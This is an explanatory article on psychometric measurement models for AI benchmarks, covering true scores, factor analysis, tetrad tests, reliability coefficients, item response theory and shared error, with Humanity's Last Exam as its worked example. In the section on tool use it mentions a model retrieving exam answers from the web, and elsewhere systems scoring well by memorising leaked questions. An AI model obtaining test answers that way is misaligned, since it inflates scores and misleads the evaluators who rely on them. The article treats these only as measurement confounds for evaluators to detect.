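# Latent-construct measurement models in AI evaluation: when a score tracks reasoning, understanding or another unobservable capability

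## Scores, constructs and error

A measurement model is a statistical model that links an attribute nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, to observable results, such as answers on a test. Psychologists have worked with these models for more than a century, in the field of psychometrics. People who evaluate artificial intelligence now face much the same problem when they try to judge from a count of correct answers whether a system reasons or understands. Writing down a measurement model forces them to state what must be true for that count to be evidence about the attribute.

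*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 difficult academic questions from over a hundred subjects. The best score on the full set was 8.0%, from OpenAI's model o1. (Two models that could not read images scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the text-only questions.) In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The results table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the model's score as 74.2% with tools, in a row labelled "Multidisciplinary reasoning", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists reasoning among the areas of improvement. How much does this rise of 66 points in 22 months show about reasoning?

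A benchmark is a task together with a metric, which people use to represent some ability. In an exam-style benchmark, each question is an item, and the percentage of correct answers is the score. Reasoning is a construct, an attribute that people want the test to measure and cannot observe. Each right or wrong answer is an indicator, an observed result that someone takes as evidence of the construct. A whole benchmark score can also serve as an indicator when researchers compare many benchmarks at once. In a statistical model, a latent variable stands for the construct and has an unobserved value for each test-taker. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that computer scientists tend to treat the construct and its measurement as the same thing, and then cannot notice when the two differ.

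Measurement error is anything other than the construct that affects an indicator. This is broader than the everyday sense of a mistake or a faulty instrument.

### What else could have moved the score

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam mix knowledge with reasoning. One sample question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in the tail of hummingbirds supports, and somebody who knows the anatomy hardly needs to reason. Another is a calculation in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, where recall alone is unlikely to be enough. Both count equally towards the score. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the mixture, describing the exam as "a focused measure of technical knowledge and reasoning". They say that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously. By the end of the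 same year, *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on AI agents that used the exam, described it as a test of "reasoning capabilities" whose questions probe "genuine understanding", and no longer mentioned knowledge.

Tool use is another possible source of measurement error. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids, according to a web summary of its model card. The difference of 7.9 points is about the size of o1's entire score in 2025. Looking things up introduces error if the construct is what a system can work out on its own, but it is part of what is being measured if the construct is the ability to solve hard problems with ordinary research aids. In the second case, evaluators only need to stop the model from finding the exam's answers. For Mythos Preview, they tried to do this by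 blocking known sources that discuss the exam and marking an answer wrong when they confirmed that the model had retrieved it from one.

Phan and colleagues call the models' low initial scores "partially by design" because of how the exam's questions were selected. They attribute the scores above zero to noise in the models' answers. Before a question could enter the exam, its contributor had to try it on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human review.

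Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. If we remove the questions it gets right on one attempt, about 900 remain, and its score on those is zero by construction. On a second attempt it will get about 90 of them right, or 10%, though the model has not changed. More generally, if questions were selected because the models of the day had failed them, those models would have scored near zero however well they reasoned. The rise from 8% to 74.2% is therefore a ninefold increase only in the score.

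### Reliability and validity

Errors can be random or systematic. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct its users say it measures, though psychometricians disagree about what this requires.

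Jacobs and Wallach give an example of poor reliability. A statistical model gave a New York schoolteacher with over 26 years of experience an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Humanity's Last Exam has no trouble of that sort, at least as far as re-running a model goes. Suppose a model's answers to the 2,500 questions vary independently from run to run. For a model that averages 74.2%, the standard deviation of the score over repeated runs is then at most 0.9 points, and it only gets that high if every question is equally uncertain. Luck cannot explain a rise of 66 points. The same calculation gives a rough figure for reliability. Among the six models that Phan and colleagues tested on the full set, scores ran from 2.7% to 8.0%, with a variance of about 4.3 squared points. Run-to-run noise accounts for at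 most about 0.2 of that, so the reliability is about 0.95 or better. (This ignores other sources of random error, such as an inconsistent grader. It is also specific to those six models: reliability is a share of the variance within a group, and in a group of near-identical models the same noise would make up much more of it.)

A test can be highly reliable without measuring anything worth measuring. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom illustrates this in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* with an invented test of three items, which are whether the person would like to be a military leader, an arithmetic problem, and whether the person is over six feet tall. The tester adds up the marks and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Nobody would say that this test measures an attribute of interest, but it would probably be highly reliable, because scores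 would differ a great deal between people and each person would get much the same score tomorrow as today.

### The obtained score, the true score and the construct

Classical test theory, the standard psychometric account of reliability, treats the obtained score, which a test-taker gets on one occasion, as the sum of a true score and random error. The true score is the average that the same test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same test, though people easily mistake it for the construct.

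People can't be tested endlessly under identical conditions, because they remember, learn and get tired. The standard textbook, by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, handles this with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases any effect of the question from his mind, and asks again, many times over. The proportion of favourable answers is Mr. Brown's true score.

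A language model can repeat an exam without remembering earlier attempts, as long as nobody changes its parameters and each run starts in a fresh session. An evaluator who averages 100 runs can bring the uncertainty from re-running below a tenth of a point. If the same input always produces the same output, a single run gives the true score exactly. Web search makes the conditions harder to repeat because the web changes between runs. AI evaluators can therefore learn true scores much more precisely than psychologists can.

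The result is still specific to the questions, prompt and tools used. The definition of a true score doesn't refer to a construct. Borsboom points out that every conceivable test has a true score, including the test with the military leader and the letters in the name.

He also shows that a construct score and a true score can differ even when a test measures the right thing. For example, a diagnostic test for Alzheimer's disease might correctly identify 80% of the patients who have it, with purely random errors. If having the disease is coded as 1 and not having it as 0, a patient with the disease has a construct score of 1 but a true score of 0.80, the average result over repeated testing. If the test correctly clears 70% of the patients without the disease, each of them has a construct score of 0 and a true score of 0.30.

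Two AI systems could each have a true score of exactly 74% on Humanity's Last Exam, known without error, even though one works out the answers and the other memorised them from a leaked copy of the questions and answers during training. Repeating the exam would not tell the systems apart, but new questions might. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions for this reason, since a system that had memorised the public ones should do worse on it. This is a different kind of evidence from repeated runs, and it depends on a theory of how reasoning and memorising would differ in their effects.

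### From Edgeworth to AI benchmarks

The idea of a true score comes from astronomy. Astronomers who measured a planet's position several times got slightly different results and took the average as the best estimate. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating marks for student essays the same way, taking the average judgement of competent critics as the true mark. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how measurement error weakens the correlation between two sets of scores and how to correct for it. In a companion paper he argued that a single general ability explained the correlations between children's results in different school subjects. Novick set out the axioms of classical test theory in 1966, and his book with Lord followed in 1968.

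Astronomers assumed that errors cancel out around a planet's real position, and that assumption could be false. In classical test theory, however, errors average zero because of how Lord and Novick defined the true score. Borsboom quotes Philip Levy's 1969 remark that "nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory". Saying that an obtained score is a true score plus error therefore does not establish whether a test measures anything. To get testable predictions, a researcher has to add assumptions about how different tests or items relate to one another.

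These ideas reached computer science late. In a 2021 conference paper, Jacobs and Wallach wrote that measurement modelling was largely missing from the field. One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because their access to care differed, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More precise cost data would not have corrected this. Also in 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised AI benchmarks that use limited collections of tasks to measure general ability, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

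### How benchmark authors treat their constructs

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how far developers of language-model benchmarks attend to these measurement problems. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model to 522, and reading by 29 experts to 445, which the experts then coded using a fixed list of questions. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the review's percentages are best read as approximate.

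Reasoning was the target in 18.5% of the articles. Of all the articles, 78.2% defined what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 41% of articles therefore had a widely agreed definition, and 59% had a contested one or none. In *Measuring what matters*, a short public summary of the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) put the second group at "roughly half", which looks a little low.

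Reused material was common, but the review reports its frequency inconsistently. In the results section, 42.6% of articles took data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams and other existing sources. In the recommendations, 38.2% is the figure for benchmarks and exams combined, which is impossible if the first figure is right. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, to show how reuse can cause problems. Its problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model copes with larger numbers.

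Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
- Measure that and nothing else, for instance by testing separately whether models can handle the answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
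- Disclose any reuse of older data, and compare results on the old and new versions.
- Check for contamination (test material in the training data) and hold some items back.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests.
- Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from a lack of the target ability or from something else.
- Argue for validity explicitly, from the definition through the task to the final claim.

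Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems intended to probe informal reasoning. Its creators say that the problems are difficult in both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues would like the two to be assessed separately. Arithmetic errors are another confounder, which could be removed by giving every model a calculator. Scores also drop significantly on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because contamination has inflated scores on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, but that using it to support claims about logical reasoning in general requires further argument. Further argument is also needed to infer "multidisciplinary reasoning" from a score of 74.2% on a set of closed-ended academic questions.

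## The common-factor model, step by step

The common-factor model adds assumptions to classical test theory about how scores on different tests are related. It goes back to Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which proposed a single general ability. Researchers use the model to check whether one unobserved quantity could account for the correlations among several tests.

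For a single benchmark, the model is

x = λθ + ε

Here x is an AI system's score on the benchmark, θ (theta) is the system's value on the latent variable, λ (lambda) is the benchmark's factor loading, which is the same for every system, and ε (epsilon) is the measurement error. With several benchmarks, each has its own x, λ and ε, marked by a subscript, but a system's θ is the same across all of them.

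The algebra is simplest with standardized scores. To standardize, an evaluator subtracts the systems' average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. θ has no natural unit, so by convention it gets the same mean and variance. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, points out that researchers have to assign a scale to every latent variable.

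Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.6 and a system has a θ of 1.5, meaning 1.5 standard deviations above the average system. Its expected score is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If it scores 0.5, then ε is −0.4, but the evaluator sees only the 0.5.

Researchers who use the model assume that:

- errors average zero,
- errors are unrelated to θ,
- errors on different benchmarks are unrelated to each other.

Assuming that errors average zero does not restrict the model, because any constant error is already part of the benchmark's mean. The assumption that errors are unrelated to θ is stronger, and evaluators cannot test it from the scores. If more capable systems have also seen more leaked test questions, part of the error rises with θ, and the analysis cannot distinguish that part from a higher loading. For example, if reasoning contributes 0.6 to the slope and leaked questions add 0.2, the estimated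 loading will be 0.8, and the model will fit just as well as it would without the leak. Only the assumption that errors are unrelated to each other has consequences that an evaluator can check.

Bollen divides the error term into random error and a specific component, which is systematic but peculiar to one indicator. For example, if a reasoning benchmark has questions in Python, a system's knowledge of Python affects its score on every run. An evaluator can average out the random error by running the benchmark repeatedly, but this doesn't remove the specific component.

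### From loadings to correlations

In this model, two benchmarks correlate only because both depend on θ. For standardized scores, the correlation is the average of x₁ × x₂ across systems. Substituting the equation for each score gives

x₁x₂ = (λ₁θ + ε₁)(λ₂θ + ε₂) = λ₁λ₂θ² + λ₁θε₂ + λ₂θε₁ + ε₁ε₂

The average of θ² is 1, because θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two middle terms average zero because errors are unrelated to θ, and the last term averages zero because the errors are unrelated to each other. That leaves

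r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

so the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The same steps for one benchmark give a variance of 1 = λ² + (variance of ε). A benchmark with a loading of 0.6 therefore owes 36% of its variance to θ and 64% to error.

Take four invented benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. (The numbers come from William Revelle's textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, where they belong to four unnamed tests.) Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives six correlations:

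| Benchmark | Loading | Share of variance from θ | Correlation with 2 | Correlation with 3 | Correlation with 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | | | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | | | |

### Local independence

Among systems with the same θ, these four benchmarks would not correlate, because only the errors would vary. This is called local independence, meaning that indicators are unrelated once the latent variable is held constant.

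Suppose an exam has two questions. Half the systems taking it are strong and have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while the other half are weak and have a 30% chance. Within each half, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting the other right. Across all the systems, 60% get any given question right, so if the questions were unrelated, 36% would get both right. In fact 45% do, which is the average of 81% for the strong systems and 9% for the weak ones. The association between the questions comes entirely from the mixture of strong and weak systems.

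Bollen distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the assumption. In the strong form, the indicators are independent once the factor is held constant. In the weak form, they only need to be linearly uncorrelated once the factor is held constant, which is enough to derive r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂.

If a correlation remains, a researcher can always add another latent variable to account for it. The bifactor model, for example, gives each group of items its own factor in addition to the general one. Local independence is therefore close to unfalsifiable unless the researcher limits the number of factors, for example by claiming that one is enough.

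Some psychometricians use local independence to define a latent variable. Bollen's counterexample is a survey that measured morale and a sense of belonging with three questions each, where the answer to one question partly influenced the answer to the next. Under the local-independence definition, morale would stop being a latent variable because of the order of the questions, which seems odd. Bollen prefers to call a variable latent when a sample contains no values for it, so temperature was latent until people had accurate thermometers. Local independence is then an assumption about the indicators that can be false. It may fail, for example, when an evaluator asks a model several exam questions in the same conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

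### How many benchmarks are enough

An evaluator estimates the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. With only one benchmark, there are no correlations to use, just its variance of 1, which equals λ² plus the error variance. A loading of 0.9 with an error variance of 0.19 fits perfectly, and so does a loading of 0.3 with an error variance of 0.91. Testing more systems does not help the evaluator choose between them. For the same reason, the score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, taken alone, cannot show how strongly the benchmark is related to the factor.

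Two benchmarks provide only one correlation, 0.72, for estimating two unknown loadings. The loadings could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.75 and 0.96. The traditional solution is to assume that the tests are parallel, with equal loadings and equal error variances. Both loadings would then be the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85, which is wrong for both benchmarks here. Revelle's chapter notes that nobody can test this assumption with two tests alone.

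With three benchmarks, the loadings follow from the correlations:

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = λ₁²

In the example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, the square of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.64 for benchmark 2 and 0.49 for benchmark 3. (Strictly, all three loadings could also be negative, with θ running in the opposite direction, but this only changes which end of the scale counts as high.)

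Three correlations and three unknowns nearly always produce a solution, whether or not a common factor exists. If the correlation between benchmarks 2 and 3 were 0.40 rather than 0.56, for example, λ₁² would be 1.13, which is impossible because θ cannot account for 113% of a benchmark's variance. When the solution is possible, one factor fits the three benchmarks perfectly, so the fit is not evidence that a common factor exists.

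A fourth benchmark changes this, because there are now six correlations and only four loadings. The four benchmarks can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same answer each time:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, so the three must agree if the model is correct. The differences between them are called tetrads. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* (Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant, 2008) proves that, for any number of tests, every equation a one-factor model imposes on the correlations follows from tetrads of this kind. If two of the three products each equal the third, they also equal each other, so four benchmarks provide two independent checks, or two degrees of freedom.

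Suppose the correlation between benchmarks 3 and 4 had been 0.60 instead of 0.42, perhaps because both use an answer format that some systems handle badly. The products would be 0.432, 0.3024 and 0.3024. A single factor could not produce these six correlations, because the loading of benchmark 3 would be 0.70 when calculated from benchmarks 1, 2 and 3, but 0.84 when calculated from benchmarks 1, 3 and 4.

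Observed correlations come from a limited number of systems, so the products never match exactly. With 50 independently sampled systems, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.12. An observed value of 0.60 would be only one and a half standard errors too high. Drton and colleagues suggest dividing each tetrad by its estimated standard error and comparing the result with a normal distribution, an approximation that is accurate in large samples.

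### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, software estimates the loadings without the researcher specifying in advance which tests load on which factors. The researcher decides how many factors to keep and usually names them afterwards. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher sets the number of factors and fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, then checks whether the correlations are consistent with that structure. Bollen describes the two methods as points on a continuum, with most studies in between.

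Principal component analysis is easy to confuse with exploratory factor analysis. A component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, whereas a factor is an unobserved variable that the scores depend on. Another of Revelle's chapters, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, explains that a component has to account for each test's own variance, including error, as well as the correlations between tests. This distorts the loadings. For the four benchmarks, the first component has loadings of 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73, against true values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. It accounts for 67% of the total variance, though θ accounts for only 57.5%.

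Researchers usually judge the fit of a confirmatory model by a chi-squared statistic and several indices based on it. Chi-squared measures the overall gap between the observed correlations and those that the model implies. If the model is right, it should be about as large as the degrees of freedom. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) turns any excess into misfit per degree of freedom:

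RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

where N is the number of test-takers and df the degrees of freedom. Lower is better, and 0.06 is a common cut-off. The comparative fit index (CFI) instead divides the excess by the excess of a baseline model, in which all the tests are uncorrelated, and subtracts the result from 1. Values of 0.95 or more conventionally count as good. (Where chi-squared is below the degrees of freedom, both indices treat the excess as zero.)

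RMSEA and CFI can disagree. Suppose 101 systems take four benchmarks with correlations close to those in the table, and the one-factor model has a chi-squared of 6 on 2 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is √(4/200), or 0.14, which is poor. The baseline model would have a chi-squared of about 170 on 6 degrees of freedom, so the CFI is 1 − 4/164, or 0.98, which is very good. RMSEA is unstable with so few degrees of freedom, and CFI makes the fit look better when the tests correlate strongly, so it would be unwise to report only one.

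Even perfect fit on both would not show what θ is, because four tests of how well systems follow formatting instructions could produce the same table of correlations as four tests of reasoning. The correlations alone also could not establish that θ causes the scores.

### The reliability of a total score

Suppose an evaluator adds up the four standardized scores, as the compiler of a leaderboard might. The total is

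X = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)θ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄) = 3.0θ + the four errors

The variance due to θ is 3.0² = 9.0. The error variances are 0.19, 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64, and they simply add up, to 1.7, because the errors are unrelated. The share of the total variance that comes from θ is the reliability coefficient omega:

ω = 9.0 / (9.0 + 1.7) = 0.84

A more common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which needs no factor analysis. For k tests, it is

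α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the individual variances / variance of the total)

In the example, alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10.7) = 0.835. Alpha equals omega when all the loadings are equal. When the loadings differ, alpha is lower than omega, provided that the errors are unrelated, but in this example it is only slightly lower.

According to Revelle's chapter, alpha is by far the most common estimate of reliability, even though many psychometricians deplore its use. One reason for caution is that people read a high alpha as evidence that a test measures one thing. Suppose a test has ten items on chess and ten on French vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.5 between items on the same subject and 0 between items on different subjects. Its alpha is 0.86, higher than that of the four benchmarks, though it measures two unrelated abilities.

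Omega also differs from the reliability an evaluator would find by re-running the benchmarks. Suppose only 5% of each benchmark's variance changes from run to run. Random error then contributes 0.2 to the total's variance of 10.7, and the re-run reliability is 0.98. Omega is still 0.84, because it counts each benchmark's specific component as error. Revelle's chapter explains that the specific component and random error cannot be separated unless people take the test at least twice, which is expensive with humans and quite cheap with language models. It therefore makes sense to report both figures for AI benchmarks, since 0.98 measures how repeatable the total is and 0.84 measures how much of its variance reflects what the four benchmarks have in common.

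### Weaker correlations with everything else

Unreliable scores correlate less with other variables than the construct does. Suppose θ correlates 0.60 with an outside criterion, such as how well each system performs in a year of real research work. If a benchmark's errors are unrelated to the criterion, its correlation with the criterion is its loading times 0.60. Benchmark 4 would therefore have a correlation of only 0.36. The total of all four benchmarks correlates with θ at √0.84, or about 0.92, so its correlation with the criterion would be 0.55.

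The criterion is likely to be imperfect too. If its reliability is 0.70, the observed correlation falls further, to 0.60 × √(0.84 × 0.70) = 0.46. Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.46 / √(0.84 × 0.70) = 0.60

The correction depends on which reliability is used. The re-run figure of 0.98 for the total would give a corrected correlation of 0.56, which is too low because that figure leaves the specific components uncorrected. The correction can also give a value that is too high. If research work and the benchmarks both happen to reward knowledge of Python, part of the observed correlation comes from that knowledge rather than θ, and dividing by the reliabilities magnifies that part.

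Researchers disagree about whether to use the formula. According to Revelle's chapter, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter recommend correcting all measures for unreliability, while Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh would rather estimate the relations between latent variables in a single model. Revelle expects both approaches to lead to almost the same conclusions. Either way, a weak correlation between a benchmark and real-world performance may be due to a poor measure, so it doesn't show that the construct is irrelevant.

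### Why nobody can calculate θ exactly

Even if a researcher knows all four loadings exactly and has unlimited data, the model does not determine each system's θ, because each system has five unknowns (θ and the four errors) and only four scores. Psychometricians call this factor-score indeterminacy.

The best linear estimate of θ weights the strong benchmarks more heavily:

estimate = 0.55x₁ + 0.26x₂ + 0.16x₃ + 0.11x₄

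Across systems, this estimate correlates with θ at about 0.94, slightly better than the unweighted total's 0.92. The square of the estimate's correlation, 0.883, is the share of θ's variance that the scores can predict.

So θ is the estimate plus a remainder, which has a variance of 0.117 and is unrelated to all four scores. Now construct an alternative by subtracting the remainder from the estimate instead of adding it. This second set of values has the same mean, the same variance and the same correlation with every benchmark as the first, and it leaves errors that satisfy all the same assumptions. Nothing in the model or the data favours one set over the other. The correlation between them is

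0.883 − 0.117 = 0.77

which is the lowest possible for any two admissible sets. The remainder has a standard deviation of 0.34. A system with an estimate of 1.0 might therefore have a θ of 1.34 in one set and 0.66 in the other, and two systems with similar estimates can easily swap places.

Testing more systems will not reduce this indeterminacy, because it is not sampling error. Running each benchmark more times removes some random error but not the benchmark's specific component. Adding benchmarks does help if they have high loadings. By the formula that Bollen gives, the squared correlation between θ and a simple sum of indicators with loadings of 0.7 is about 0.91 for ten indicators and 0.98 for fifty. The lowest correlation between admissible sets of scores would then be 0.81 for ten and 0.96 for fifty. Weak benchmarks add very little. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* extends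 the example to six tests by adding loadings of 0.5 and 0.4, and the lowest correlation rises only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Infinitely many sets of factor scores fit any common-factor model equally well. Waller (2023) complains in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that few textbooks mention this problem. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) treats it as a threat to validity because it blurs the link between a factor and the concept that researchers want to measure.

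McDonald (2003) replies in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* that if the tests are a sample from an infinite domain of possible items, the whole domain would define the attribute uniquely, and the indeterminacy results from having seen only part of it. This seems mathematically right, but someone has to specify which items belong to the domain. That is fairly easy for vocabulary, whereas for reasoning it requires a theory of what reasoning is, and people who disagree about the theory will sample from different domains.

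Evaluators can still compare systems that are far apart. Two systems whose estimates differ by three standard deviations will be in the same order in almost any admissible set of factor scores. But evaluators have reason not to read much into small differences in a factor score, even when the software reports it to many decimal places.

### Right and wrong answers

The linear model is awkward for single exam questions, where the only possible results are 0 and 1. A straight line would eventually predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead:

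P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system with ability θ answers the item correctly. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises around that point.

On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a system of average ability (θ = 0) has an 18% chance of answering correctly, since 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 0.18. At θ = 1 the chance is 50%, and at θ = 2 it is 82%. If the discrimination a were only 0.5, the chances at θ = 0 and θ = 2 would be 38% and 62%, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence of high ability. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in the linear model. If a system answers correctly whenever a continuous score like x passes a threshold, a is roughly 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.6 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.3.

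For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter allows for guessing. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that AI evaluators should adopt methods from human testing, write this version as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where c is the chance that a system of very low ability gets the item right. With four options and c = 0.25, the average system's chance on the item above rises from 18% to 39%.

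IRT also requires local independence. At a given θ, the probability of answering two items correctly must equal the product of the separate probabilities, which is doubtful when both items depend on the same passage.

IRT is useful for AI evaluation mainly because it separates a system's ability from the difficulty of the questions, whereas a percentage score mixes the two. The same average system would score 18% on a benchmark of items like the one above and 82% on a benchmark of equally discriminating items with difficulty −1. When organisers keep only the questions that current models fail, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam, they are mostly selecting for high difficulty (b). To put two benchmarks on the same scale, evaluators need some shared items or a shared group of systems.

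They can also use fewer questions. If a system keeps failing hard items, even harder ones add little information, so an adaptive test would move to easier ones. Zhuang and colleagues report that another team accurately estimated models' full scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from 100 selected items.

Fitting the curve can expose faulty items as well. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, some items have negative discrimination, meaning better systems are less likely to get them right. The worst case, a question about why demand for rentals had decreased, was caused by an annotation error. Averaging the marks would have penalised the better systems for this error without anyone noticing.

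An IRT ability is still relative to a population. Zhuang and colleagues explain that an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the test-takers whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. If an evaluator recalibrates the scale on a stronger generation of models, the same system will get a lower number even though it hasn't changed.

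## When errors are shared between tests

The common-factor model assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. This assumption is doubtful in AI evaluation, where many benchmarks share answer formats, language-model graders and source material from public web pages. The effect of an error depends on how widely it is shared. Random error changes from run to run, and specific error belongs to a single item or benchmark. Shared systematic error is the same on every run and affects several benchmarks at once. If five benchmarks all require answers in a strict format, a system that gets the format wrong loses marks on all five.

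To see what averaging does to each, add a nuisance η (eta), such as skill with the format, to the equation for a standardized score:

x = λθ + γη + ε

The benchmark's loading on the nuisance is γ (gamma), and ε now contains only random and specific error. If k benchmarks have the same loadings, and η is unrelated to θ, the variance of a system's average score is

λ² + γ² + (variance of ε)/k

Averaging 100 benchmarks reduces the combined variance from random and specific error to a hundredth of its value for one benchmark. The nuisance term γ² doesn't shrink, because the same η enters every score.

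A shared error can also be the same for every system. If a grader adds two points to every system's score, correlations and rankings don't change, but any claim about an absolute level, such as "refuses 95% of harmful requests", will be wrong.

### A format shared by two benchmarks

In the earlier example, four invented benchmarks had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Suppose benchmarks 3 and 4 now use the same rigid answer format, and skill with that format accounts for 20% of the variance of each, replacing part of the unrelated error. This raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 and leaves the other five correlations unchanged. The three tetrad products are then 0.446, 0.302 and 0.302. Because they are unequal, the evaluator can tell that some errors are shared, but not which benchmarks share them. The same six correlations would arise if benchmarks 1 and 2 shared the error instead,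 with loadings of 0.74, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.73 and an excess correlation of 0.23 between benchmarks 1 and 2. Benchmark 3 would then be the best measure of the construct rather than the third best. To choose between the two explanations, the evaluator has to examine the benchmarks and see which ones share a format.

Reliability coefficients do not help detect shared errors. When errors are shared, the variance of the total score rises from 10.7 to 11.1 and the construct's share of it falls from 84% to 81%, yet Cronbach's alpha rises from 0.835 to 0.853.

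### A nuisance in every benchmark

Now suppose four other benchmarks each load 0.6 on reasoning and 0.5 on one nuisance, say exposure to leaked questions, which is unrelated to reasoning. Every correlation is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61

All three products are 0.61 × 0.61, or 0.372, so the tetrad test finds nothing. One factor with a loading of √0.61, or 0.78, on each benchmark fits perfectly. The variance of the total score consists of

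- (4 × 0.6)² = 5.76 from reasoning
- (4 × 0.5)² = 4.00 from the nuisance
- 4 × 0.39 = 1.56 from random and specific error

which adds up to 11.32. Omega counts everything the benchmarks have in common, so it is (5.76 + 4.00)/11.32 = 0.86, slightly better than for the original four benchmarks. Reasoning accounts for only 5.76/11.32, or 51%.

Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would raise omega further. With 100 of them, omega would exceed 0.99, while the share due to reasoning would be 59%, its maximum. A system one standard deviation above average in reasoning, with average exposure to leaks, has an expected score of 0.6 on every benchmark. A system with average reasoning and exposure 1.2 standard deviations above average has the same expected scores, so the four scores could not distinguish the two systems.

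The fit is perfect because the nuisance has the same weight relative to reasoning in all four benchmarks. An analysis of correlations can detect a shared error only if it has more relative weight in some tests than in others. Real benchmarks probably fall between the two cases. Hardy and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of dependence between items on AI leaderboards.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key, like those in SQuAD, mostly cause error specific to that benchmark, and they lower the scores of the best systems the most. If 5% of the key is wrong, a system that is always right scores 95%. A system that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the mistakes, which suggests that the key was in its training data.

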